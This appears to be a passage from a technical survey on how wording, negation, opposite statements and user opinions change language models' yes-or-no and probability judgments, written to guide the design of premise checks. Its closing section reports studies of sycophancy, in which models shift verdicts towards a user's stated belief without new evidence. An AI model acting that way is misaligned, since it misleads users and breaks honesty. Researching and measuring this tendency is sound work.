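Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for the three more consistent models, but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These two also agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts, as one would expect if both defaulted to the same answer on most questions. All five models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the large gap between raw consistency and kappa.

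Some of the changed answers may also have been reasonable. One original question was whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases was whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. A person could think free university fair and still oppose it as a policy. Only one person, a co-author, checked all the paraphrases for equivalence.

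Opinion questions can show that a paraphrase is enough to flip a verdict when the randomness is off, but not how often this happens to a premise like "Steel is a metal", where the model's training text overwhelmingly supports one answer. The flip rate should be lower for well-known facts, because a model is probably close to undecided on many opinion questions, and Huang found that a small push matters most in that state. Since opinions have no answer key, the study also doesn't measure whether the stable verdicts were right.

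### Antonyms and requests for agreement

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes-or-no questions by substituting synonyms, substituting antonyms, adding phrases that seek agreement, and adding stronger versions of those phrases. Many of the open and commercial models they tested became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question sought agreement. Substituting antonyms especially reduced consistency.

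Replacing a word with its antonym is a harder test than replacing it with a synonym, because an antonym normally reverses the right answer. If the right answer to "Is lead heavy?" is yes, the right answer to "Is lead light?" is no. A model that answers yes to everything always passes the synonym test and always fails the antonym test, so a developer who tries only synonyms can mistake a habit of answering yes for stable knowledge.

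Takayama and colleagues found that some of these tendencies were present before assistant training and that the training did not fully remove them. In an earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after rewording, and found that worked examples in the prompt reduced the inconsistency. Worked examples also recentred the margins of Qwen3-0.6B, so recentring may explain the reduced inconsistency.

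Asking more recent models to agree can make them less likely to say yes. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, using a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). On average, the models said yes to 48% of the neutral questions, 41% of those with "right?" and 68% of those with "maybe?".

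The effect of "right?" depended on the age of the model. It raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, the effect ranged from a 7-point increase in Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point decrease in Sonnet 5.5. The small increases in the older models were mostly not significant, and part of them came from a tendency to answer "yes", since they shrank when letters replaced "yes" and "no" as the answers. The decreases in the newer models remained after that change.

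Even for the neutral question, the share of yeses depended on the wording. It fell from 48% to 31% when the prompt named both options, and rose to 71% when the question became "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh tested both options of every decision, so a model that always preferred one and rejected the other would have said yes exactly half the time. The models must often have approved both options at 71% and rejected both at 31%. This can be consistent, because either name can be good enough without being better than the other. A premise check therefore needs separate cut-offs for "Is this plausible?" and "Is this true?", even if a developer thinks of them as the same question.

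Small changes in a question's form can also change a model's answers about what words mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, with nine variants of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, the variants produced both possible verdicts, though one differing answer in nine was enough to count. However, a variant that asked about disagreement and also contained a negation had the largest effect in five of the models, and it shifted GPT-4's measured judgment by as much as 0.56.

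### When "yes" can affirm either side

A shift that large need not mean that the model's judgment changed, because negation can change which proposition a "yes" affirms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), an expanded version of Huang's moral-dilemma study, separated the verdict from the word "yes" and its position. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) also examined which proposition the "yes" affirms.

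They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, with extended reasoning off or low for most of them. The models judged short moral stories in six languages. There were up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. The team varied the question in these ways:

- The form was plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), a choice between two terms ("wrong or right?"), a question ending in "or not?", or negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?").
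- Every question also had a version with the opposite term, such as "right" for "wrong".
- The model replied with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

The team then classified the same replies in two ways. First, they applied a fixed rule to the opening word only, counting "yes" as affirming the term in the question and "no" as rejecting it. Second, they had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the whole sentence and record which side it took. Native readers of four languages also labelled 400 of the replies. They agreed with the judge on 95.5% of these and never put a reply on the opposite side.

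For each model and language, the team scored every story using different forms of question and answer, then correlated the scores. The median correlation was at least 0.90 for every pair of forms they compared, except those that used the yes or no that opened the answer to a negative question. Scores from that word had a median correlation of only 0.73 with scores from the plain question, and the correlation was negative for some models and languages.

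The opening word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Stronger judge models reviewed a sample of these conflicts and agreed with how the sentence had been read in 93% to 96% of the negative cases, but in about half of the plain ones. The true rate for plain questions is therefore probably below 2%, while most of the conflicts found after negative questions are real.

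A reply to the question "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" can express disapproval as "No, I don't agree", where "no" rejects the idea of agreeing, or as "Yes, I don't agree", where "yes" confirms the negative statement in the question. It can likewise express approval as "Yes, I agree" or "No, I do agree". All four forms occurred in the replies, so a program that reads only the first word can't tell approval from disapproval.

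People also vary in how they answer negative questions. English speakers who disagree may answer one with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, "hai" (yes) in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. German and French have separate words, "doch" and "si", for contradicting a negative.

The 31.3% figure is an average over six languages and many constructions, so it would be a mistake to apply it to "Wasn't it wrong?" in English. The table gives the share of replies in which "yes" meant the term in the question and "no" meant its opposite, averaged over the eight models. A share of 1 means this simple rule always works, and 0 means it always reverses the answer.

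| Language | "Don't you think it was wrong?" | "Wasn't it wrong?" | "Do you not agree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| French | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.80 | no equivalent tested | 0.42 |
| Korean | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

In English, the rule works for "Wasn't it wrong?" but usually fails for "Do you not agree?", although both are negative questions. The models also differed on "Do you not agree?". Their shares ran from 0.01 to 0.50, so one model used "yes" almost exclusively to confirm that it did not agree, while for another the first word barely indicated its position. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by reversing the rule for all negative questions or by reusing one model's rule for another.

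### What stayed the same in the replies

When the models replied freely in full sentences, their answers hardly changed after a negative question. The median correlation between free replies to negative and plain questions was 0.94. Huang and colleagues also compared the scores with published human ratings of how wrong the acts were. The correlation for free replies was 0.63 with both forms of question, while for the opening yes or no it fell from 0.60 with plain questions to 0.25 with negative ones.

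High correlations were partly expected, because the stories range from harmless acts to obvious violations and any competent model will rank them in roughly the same order. When the team removed what the models had in common, the median correlations between formats fell to between 0.46 and 0.93. Scores for individual stories typically moved by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' positions were therefore stable overall, but less stable in the details that distinguish the models.

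Sampling noise was also small. When the team ran an identical prompt three times and asked for a free-form sentence, the replies took different sides in 2.5% of cases after a plain question and 4.0% after a negative one. Changing the terms of the question, for example from "wrong" and "right" to "oppose" and "support", had a larger effect. With letter answers, the median correlation between answers to one pair of terms and answers to another was 0.82, compared with 0.72 between different models given the same terms. Some of the difference between term pairs is legitimate, since a person can think an act wrong without opposing it.

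Translation changes the wording more than any paraphrase does, but much of what distinguished each model's scores persisted across languages. The team took each model's scores in each language, removed the part that all the models shared, and looked for the most similar set among the other 47. With letter answers, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, against about 5 by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 of 48 cases, perhaps because those scores were usually at one end of the scale, which left less room for differences of degree.

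The models leaned towards "no" even on plain questions. To measure this bias, the team took the share of replies that called an act wrong when the question was "Was it wrong?", subtracted the share that did so when the question was "Was it right?", and halved the difference. A model with no preference for either answer would score zero. The average score was −0.11, and the score was negative for every model in every language. A score of −0.11 would result if, for example, 60% of replies called an act wrong when the question was "Was it wrong?" and 82% did when it was "Was it right?".

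The averages for individual models ranged from −0.05 for the two GPT models to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. The lean also appeared in German, where Braun had found no clear pattern.

When the models answered with letters, they leaned slightly the other way. On average, they preferred the statement containing the term in the question by 0.08 and the statement listed second by 0.05. So a model asked whether an act was wrong was a little less likely to call it wrong if it had to say yes or no, and a little more likely if it had to pick a letter. A general reluctance to accept what the question proposes would not easily explain both results.

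### What a premise check should ask

When a question is worded negatively, then, most of the instability comes from how a program interprets the word "yes", and the model's judgment barely changes. The developer can also measure and correct the model's bias towards answering "no". Paraphrasing is a harder problem because it can change the judgment itself. Qwen-3 8B answered one wording of a TruthfulQA question correctly and another incorrectly, and interpreting its replies differently would not have made its judgment stable.

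A premise check should use a plain, positive question that quotes the premise in full, such as "Is the following statement true? Steel is a metal." It should leave out "isn't", "do you not agree" and "right?". Quoting matters most when the premise is itself negative. A program that automatically turns "Copper is not magnetic" into a question may produce "Is copper not magnetic?", and a yes to that can mean either that copper is magnetic or that it is not. Entailer uses "true" and "false" as answer words, which is safer than using yes and no because "true" said of "Copper is not magnetic" has only one reading.

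Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the model's whole sentence or using letters that stand for complete statements. With letters, the program should present the options in both orders and ask both opposing versions of the question, so that preferences for a position or a term cancel out. Reading the sentence usually takes a second model call, and balancing the letters takes at least four calls per premise. The paper's evidence comes from moral stories, and the biases may differ in size for facts, but "yes" after a negative is grammatically ambiguous whatever the subject.

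If a developer can make five calls per premise, it is better to use five paraphrases than to repeat the original wording five times. A premise that gets three yeses and two noes is worth looking up, even if the original wording would have gotten a yes every time.

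## Asking about the opposite statement

Unlike a paraphrase, the opposite statement reverses the right answer. If a model affirms "Copper is magnetic", it should deny "Copper is not magnetic". If it gives the first a probability of 0.8, it should give the second 0.2, because exactly one of the two is true and their probabilities must sum to one. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, count any other sum as a failure, with some allowance for noise.

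Call the probability a model gives to a statement q0, and the probability it gives to the opposite q1. The complement discrepancy is then:

discrepancy = q0 + q1 − 1

It is positive when the two probabilities sum to more than one and negative when they sum to less. Researchers usually average its absolute value, because sums of 1.3 and 0.7 would otherwise cancel out. If both probabilities are above 0.5, the model has answered yes to both a statement and its opposite, so one of the answers must be wrong.

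The test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on premises that nobody has checked. Like the antonym test, it catches a model that outputs yes for every statement. But passing it doesn't show that a verdict is true. A model that gives 0.95 to "Copper is magnetic" and 0.05 to its negation passes, and so does a model that gives 0.5 to every sentence.

### Two ways to state the opposite

Suppose a box holds one token, which is either red or blue. The opposite of "The token is red" can be an explicit negation, "The token is not red", or an affirmative statement, "The token is blue". The two are equivalent here, but a model can misjudge them for different reasons. For example, it may give too little weight to the word "not", which appears only in the negation.

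An affirmative opposite works only if there are exactly two possibilities. If the box might hold a green token, a model can deny both "red" and "blue" without contradicting itself. Antonyms often have the same problem, since a parcel can be neither heavy nor light. Many premises have no affirmative opposite. For example, "A paperclip is made of steel" has none, because no single material is the alternative to steel.

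The "not" in an explicit negation belongs inside the quoted statement, because a yes to "Isn't the token red?" can mean either that the token is red or that it isn't. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by pairing "Is it true that ...?" with "Is it false that ...?".

### Verdicts on negated statements

Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that language models of the time often completed a sentence and its negation with the same word, such as "fly" for both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". In *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), Truong, Baldwin and colleagues found that larger models were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?", although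 the second question is ambiguous.

More recent models handle a single "not" well. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions with the possible answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined", and reworded each in four ways. Most were small logic problems, such as whether the ground is wet if rain makes it wet and it is raining. Others asked about plain facts, such as whether cats are mammals. One rewording negated the question, which swapped the correct answers "Yes" and "No".

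The models rarely failed on the negated version, scoring 94.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, 96.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 98.6% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 99.1% for o4-mini. Gu and Chen describe these scores as the share of cases in which a model answered both the original and the negated question correctly. That can't be correct for Claude Sonnet 4, which got only 95.1% of the originals right, so the figures may show accuracy on the negated question alone.

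Gu and Chen also asked questions with stacked negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" These were harder, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 84.6% on them. GPT-5.4 got all five versions of a nested-negation question right only half the time. High reasoning effort raised this to 94%, but it made GPT-5.4 worse on 250 questions about "all" and "some", where the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times.

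If a premise is already negative, a program should form its opposite by removing the "not". For example, it should turn "Copper is not magnetic" into "Copper is magnetic", because a model is more likely to misjudge "It is not true that copper is not magnetic".

Small open models can have trouble even with one reversal. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), four models were told to judge whether answers were correct, using "No" to mean correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.479 and Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.802. All four did better when the digit 0 meant correct, and Llama's score rose to 0.754. Much of Llama's trouble therefore came from having to say "No" when it judged an answer correct.

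*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the raw scores that models gave to a right and a wrong completion. Most models were nearly perfect on positive sentences, but all were significantly worse on negated ones, even though their internal computations responded to the negation.

Models fail far more often on open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

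Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way the open models process negation. Negation lowers the score of the original answer and raises that of a favoured alternative, but the original can still score highest if it had strong support. This task differs from checking premises because the model has to choose among countless acceptable answers and might treat such an odd question as a mistake, so the rates don't carry over to yes-or-no questions. They do show that a model can strongly favour the correct answer to a question and still mishandle the question's negation.

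### Saying no to both sides

A model's yes-or-no verdicts on a statement and its opposite can be consistent even when the probabilities behind them are not. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured these probabilities on 160 short texts, each of which had to receive exactly one of three labels. One set of labels, for example, described whether a passage supported a sentence, contradicted it or left it open. For each text and label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions.

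They read the probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in two ways. The first used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, much as Entailer does with "true" and "false". The average discrepancy was 0.293, and the model answered no to both questions in 196 pairs and yes to both in only 4. For the label "entailment", it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and just 0.42 to the statement that it did not.

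For the second reading, the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers. The average discrepancy fell to 0.122 and mostly changed direction, with the model answering yes to both a statement and its opposite in 47 cases and no to both in 10. Some of the inconsistency therefore comes from how a program extracts the probability from the model.

The answers of "no" to both a statement and its opposite fit what Huang and colleagues found with moral stories, where Qwen3.8-27B leaned towards "no" more than the other seven models. But the strength of the lean depended on the statement. Li and colleagues also worded the opposite without "not", asking whether the label was one of the other two. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the average probability should be 1/3 for statements that name one label and 2/3 for their opposites. The next-word probabilities fell short by 0.095 for single labels,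 0.169 for opposites with "not" and 0.232 for opposites without it. Because the shortfall was larger without "not", that word was not the main cause of the lean.

Even when the model was confident, giving the original statement a probability close to 0 or 1, the average discrepancy was 0.272. In many of these pairs, the model gave a probability near 0 that a label applied, but a probability well below 1 that it did not apply.

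Even Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return probabilities, was not fully consistent. Its average discrepancy on the same pairs was 0.064, and variation between runs would account for only about 0.013 of that. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average.

The study tested judgments about texts in the prompt and used one wording for each form of the opposite statement. It had no paraphrase for comparison, so it can't show how much of the discrepancy comes from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

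### A test with paraphrases for comparison

Imel and Qi (2026) made that comparison in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*. They study simulations in which language models play people, called agents, who influence one another's opinions. Each agent receives a claim, its own current probability that the claim is true, its neighbours' reported probabilities, and sometimes evidence. It returns a new probability, which the program uses in the next round.

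To test an agent, the researchers replace the claim with its opposite, subtract every probability in the prompt from one, and leave the evidence unchanged. An agent's own 0.25 becomes 0.75, and a neighbour's 0.8 becomes 0.2. Both prompts contain the same information, so the agent's two reported probabilities should sum to one.

Imel and Qi ran this test on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, which are all small open models. Qwen's reports for a statement and its opposite should sum to 1, but they came to 1.18 on average across 2,304 prompts taken from a running simulation. When the researchers put the official source back into the prompt, the average sum fell to about 0.89, so the direction of the error depended on what else the prompt contained.

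Qwen also judged 48 real claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. The sums for each claim and its negation averaged 1.19, but they differed from 1 by an average of 0.326, which is more than 0.19 because some sums were below 1. The average sum was 1.35 for claims that the evidence supported and 1.02 for refuted claims, though the sums for refuted claims still differed from 1 by an average of 0.287. Imel and Qi wrote the negations themselves, and some differ from the original claims in tense or in words such as "may", so part of the discrepancy may be legitimate.

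The cleanest test gave all three models 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is red or blue, and included a paraphrase of each claim. For every model, with and without evidence, the complement discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change a paraphrase produced. Replacing "is blue" with "is not red" increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma, so difficulty with negation can't be the whole explanation.

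When the prompt included a record stating which outcome had occurred, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs of reports summed to exactly 1, as did 210 of Llama's. Qwen's average discrepancy of 0.17 therefore came from the other 73 pairs, which must have been off by an average of about 0.67. Rounding doesn't explain errors that large, since the right answers were 0 and 1 and the prompt contained them. Qwen's failures were concentrated in situations concerning the order of events, membership of a set, and whether a number was below a threshold.

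Imel and Qi repeated some of the questions 80 times with a little randomness in the sampling. With the record in the prompt, Qwen gave the same number every time. Averaging Llama's reports gave a discrepancy of 0.168, compared with 0.200 for a single report without randomness. Repeated sampling, though easy to add to a premise check, would have removed little of the discrepancy.

Reminding the models that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to one made Gemma more consistent and left Llama's consistency unchanged when the evidence was visible. Without evidence, the reminder increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1.

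The models in this study reported probabilities after seeing other agents' reports, and the prompt instructed them to use only the numbers and evidence it contained, not outside facts. A model that judges "Steel is a metal" can use what it learned in training and has no other agents' reports to weigh. Because of these differences, the study shows that stating a claim the other way round can change a small model's probability a great deal, but not how often a model checking premises would say yes to both a claim and its opposite.

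### Averaging the two answers

The two reports give two estimates of the same quantity. One is q0, the probability that the statement is true. The other is 1 − q1, since whatever probability the opposite does not receive should belong to the statement. Imel and Qi's repair is to average them:

R = (q0 + 1 − q1) / 2

If we start from the opposite statement and swap the two reports, we get (q1 + 1 − q0) / 2, which equals 1 − R. The repaired probabilities of the statement and its opposite therefore always sum to one.

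Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to a statement and 0.38 to its opposite. These add up to 1.18, so the discrepancy is 0.18. The two estimates for the statement are 0.80 and 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and their average, R, is 0.71. The opposite then gets 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Both probabilities fall by 0.09, which is half the discrepancy.

The repair also reduces the average error. The usual measure is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the estimated probability and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. If the statement is true, the losses for the two estimates are 0.20² = 0.0400 and 0.38² = 0.1444, which average 0.0922. The loss for R is 0.29² = 0.0841, which is 0.0081 lower. If the statement is false, the loss falls from an average of 0.5122 to 0.5041 for R, again by 0.0081.

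The reduction is the same in both cases because of a general identity. For two estimates u and v and a truth value t:

((u − t)² + (v − t)²) / 2 − ((u + v) / 2 − t)² = (u − v)² / 4

Here u is q0 and v is 1 − q1, so u − v is the discrepancy. The repair lowers the average loss by a quarter of the squared discrepancy, which for a discrepancy of 0.18 is 0.18² / 4 = 0.0081.

This guarantee covers only the average of the two wordings. R lies halfway between the two estimates, so whenever they differ, R is further from the truth than the better estimate. In the example, if the statement is true, the original wording alone has a loss of 0.0400, less than half that of R. Averaging makes sense when nobody knows which wording is better, but if labelled examples show that one is reliably better, it makes more sense to use that wording alone.

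The repair also can't correct an error that both answers share. If a model gives 0.95 to "Copper is magnetic" and 0.05 to its negation, the discrepancy is zero and R is still 0.95.

A statement passes if R is above 0.5, which happens exactly when it scores higher than its opposite (q0 > q1), even if both score above 0.5. If a model gives 0.99 to a true statement and 0.93 to its opposite, R is 0.53 for the statement and 0.47 for its opposite, so both verdicts are correct despite the model's strong tendency to say yes. This works only if adding "not" lowers the score of a true statement and raises the score of a false one.

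Imel and Qi tested the repair in five-round simulations, with evidence in every prompt. The table shows the Brier loss at the end of the simulations (lower is better).

| Model | Original wording | Opposite wording | Average of the two | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

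The repair's loss was lower than the two wordings' average loss for all three models, but lower than the better wording's loss only for Gemma. R can't be more accurate than the better estimate on a single statement, but it can have a lower loss than either wording over the six situations, because the better wording can differ between situations. Suppose one wording gives estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 for two true statements, and the other leads to estimates of 0.5 and 0.9. Each wording then has an average loss of 0.13, while R is 0.7 for both statements and has a loss of 0.09. In the simulations, the repaired reports also went into the next round's prompts and changed later answers, so the guarantee for a single pair of answers doesn't determine the final losses.

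### Larger models and guaranteed bets

A model that gives probability 0.80 to a statement and 0.38 to its opposite would be certain to lose money if it bet at those probabilities. Someone could sell it a ticket on each statement at those prices, with each ticket paying 1 if its statement is true. The seller would receive 1.18 and pay out 1 whichever statement is true, making a profit of 0.18. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a set of probabilities is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce all of them.

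Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. For a statement and its opposite, this is half the discrepancy, or 0.09 in the example. The averaging repair moves each probability by the same amount.

The researchers gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked, in separate sessions, about all 14 events that these ranges can form, including opposites. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier losses between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

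The profit comes from all 14 events together, and adding events to a set never lowers it, so it is an upper limit on the discrepancy of any pair within the set. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probabilities of an event and its opposite had a sum that differed from one by at most about 0.004 on average, a tiny fraction of what Imel and Qi found in small models. For Mistral Small 3.2, the limit is about 0.4, which is too high to show how consistent its pairs were.

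GPT-5 also did well on this test. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states in the 2020 US election, and its probabilities for opposite outcomes summed to almost exactly one. Both outcomes in each pair were stated affirmatively, without a "not". GPT-5 also came out five years after the election. If it drew on the known results, its answers could have been close to 0 and 1, which makes a sum of one easier to reach.

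Both studies asked for forecasts or estimates. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) covers subjects closer to a proof's premises: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. It checked groups of nine related probabilities, and no more than 0.21% of the groups were exactly coherent. But for the typical model, the probabilities had to change by only about 1.5 percentage points per probability to become coherent for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Changes of that size would seldom flip a verdict unless the score was already near the cut-off.

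Asking related questions in one prompt also makes the answers more coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar put an event and its opposite in the same prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell significantly, and when they listed all 14 events together, it almost disappeared. A developer who only needs consistent numbers can ask about both statements in one prompt. This is a weaker test of the model's judgment, because the model can get the second number by subtracting the first from 1. Using separate prompts tests whether the answers agree without that help.

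Sentences that had nothing to do with the forecast made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and even a mention that this person's phone battery was at 70% significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases came from a note in which the person was optimistic about the stock and one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but put the probability at around 70%.

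## How the asker's suggestions move the verdict

"Is copper magnetic?" and "I'm sure copper is magnetic. Is it?" concern the same fact, but the second prompt also includes the asker's opinion. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model's answer shifts towards what the asker appears to believe or want, without new evidence. A phrase such as "right?" in the question can cause this, as can surrounding text such as an opinion, a quoted source or the claim someone hopes to prove.

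### When an opinion is evidence

Some shifts towards the user's opinion are reasonable, because people are more likely to assert something if it is true. Suppose a model gives an obscure premise a probability of 0.60, and a user would assert the premise with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the assertion should raise the model's probability to:

(0.60 × 0.8) / (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.4) = 0.75

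If the model starts with a probability of 0.01, as it might for "Copper is magnetic", the same assertion raises it only to about 0.02. So a user's assertion can reasonably decide the verdict on a borderline premise, but it shouldn't overturn a well-known fact.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate reasonable updates from sycophancy. They asked six models to estimate how likely it was that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that some behaviour was acceptable in a culture. For each outcome X and piece of evidence E, the model estimated the probability of X before seeing E, the probability of E if X were true, and the probability of E if X were false. From these, Bayes' rule gives the probability the model should assign to X once it has E:

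P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × (1 − P(X))]

This needs no answer key, because it compares the model's final answer with its own earlier estimates.

The team then asked the model for the probability of X given E in three ways: without any opinion, with the opinion of a named third person who expected X, and with the same opinion stated by the user. Since the third person's opinion is also evidence, the team counts only the additional shift when the opinion comes from the user as sycophancy. The table shows the shifts in log odds, where zero means no change.

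| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Additional shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With natural logarithms, a log-odds shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to only 52%. The small Llama models' judgments shifted a lot when the user made the suggestion but hardly at all when a third person did. Most of GPT-4o-mini's total shift also appeared when the suggestion came from a third person, so much of it may have been a response to evidence.

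This comparison assumes that the user and the third person are equally reliable. A user who describes a situation may know more about it than the prompt includes, and if so, some extra trust is reasonable. The Bayesian calculation doesn't show whether that trust is justified, because E does not include the opinion.

Across all cases, adding the user's opinion changed the average distance from the Bayesian answer only slightly, by between −0.03 and +0.06 on the probability scale. Atwell and colleagues found that the error grew when a model's estimate was already too high and usually shrank when it was too low. The increase follows from their definitions, because they looked at cases where the estimate started too high and then rose further. The error shrank in the other cases because the opinion happened to push a low estimate toward the Bayesian answer.

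They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers best followed Bayes' rule. The additional shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third person rose from −0.04 to 0.66. By their measure the model became far less sycophantic, but a third person's opinion now influenced it too.

### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied how the form of a user's message affects sycophancy. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten messages that were not questions. Five affirmed the claim and five negated it. Each set of five had one plain statement, two beliefs and two convictions, with one of each pair in the first person ("I believe that ...") and the other in the third ("The user believes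 that ...").

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale. Most replies were only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1.

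The team used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each form, averaging over affirmed and negated versions. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy:

| Form of the message | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |

Changing a question to a plain statement made by far the largest difference, 2.79. In this kind of model, that means the odds of exceeding any given score were about 16 times as high for a statement as for a question. Changing a belief to a conviction added only 0.10, and first-person wording scored 0.22 higher than third-person wording.

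Part of the gap is built into the scoring, because a question expresses no opinion for the model to agree with or avoid contradicting. The team's attempts to reduce sycophancy are better evidence. With no remedy, messages that were not questions had an estimated effect of 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced this to 0.51, and telling it to restate the message as a question before answering reduced it to 0.16. When a separate model rewrote the message as a question and passed on only that, the effect fell to −0.55.

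The separate rewrite beat the instruction, but it had the advantage of hiding the user's opinion from the answering model. Restating the message in the same prompt also beat the instruction, even though the model could still see the opinion.

The questions covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and most resembled requests for advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* announcement says that the prompts had no factually correct answer, and leaves open whether the effect extends to prompts that have one. The models should have firmer grounds for "Steel is a metal" than for a view on couples and languages, so the asker's opinion should sway them less.

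### Pressure in both directions

A model that agrees with a user may have held the same view anyway. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, deal with this by pushing the model both ways. They append a sentence such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole" to a description of a quarrel (OP is the person who posted it), then repeat the test with "is not". The score compares how often the model gives a chosen answer, A, under the two kinds of pressure:

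S = log₁₀ (share of A when pushed towards A / share of A when pushed away from A)

If a model gives answer A 80% of the time when pushed towards it and 40% when pushed away, the score S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the pressure made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to move against the pressure.

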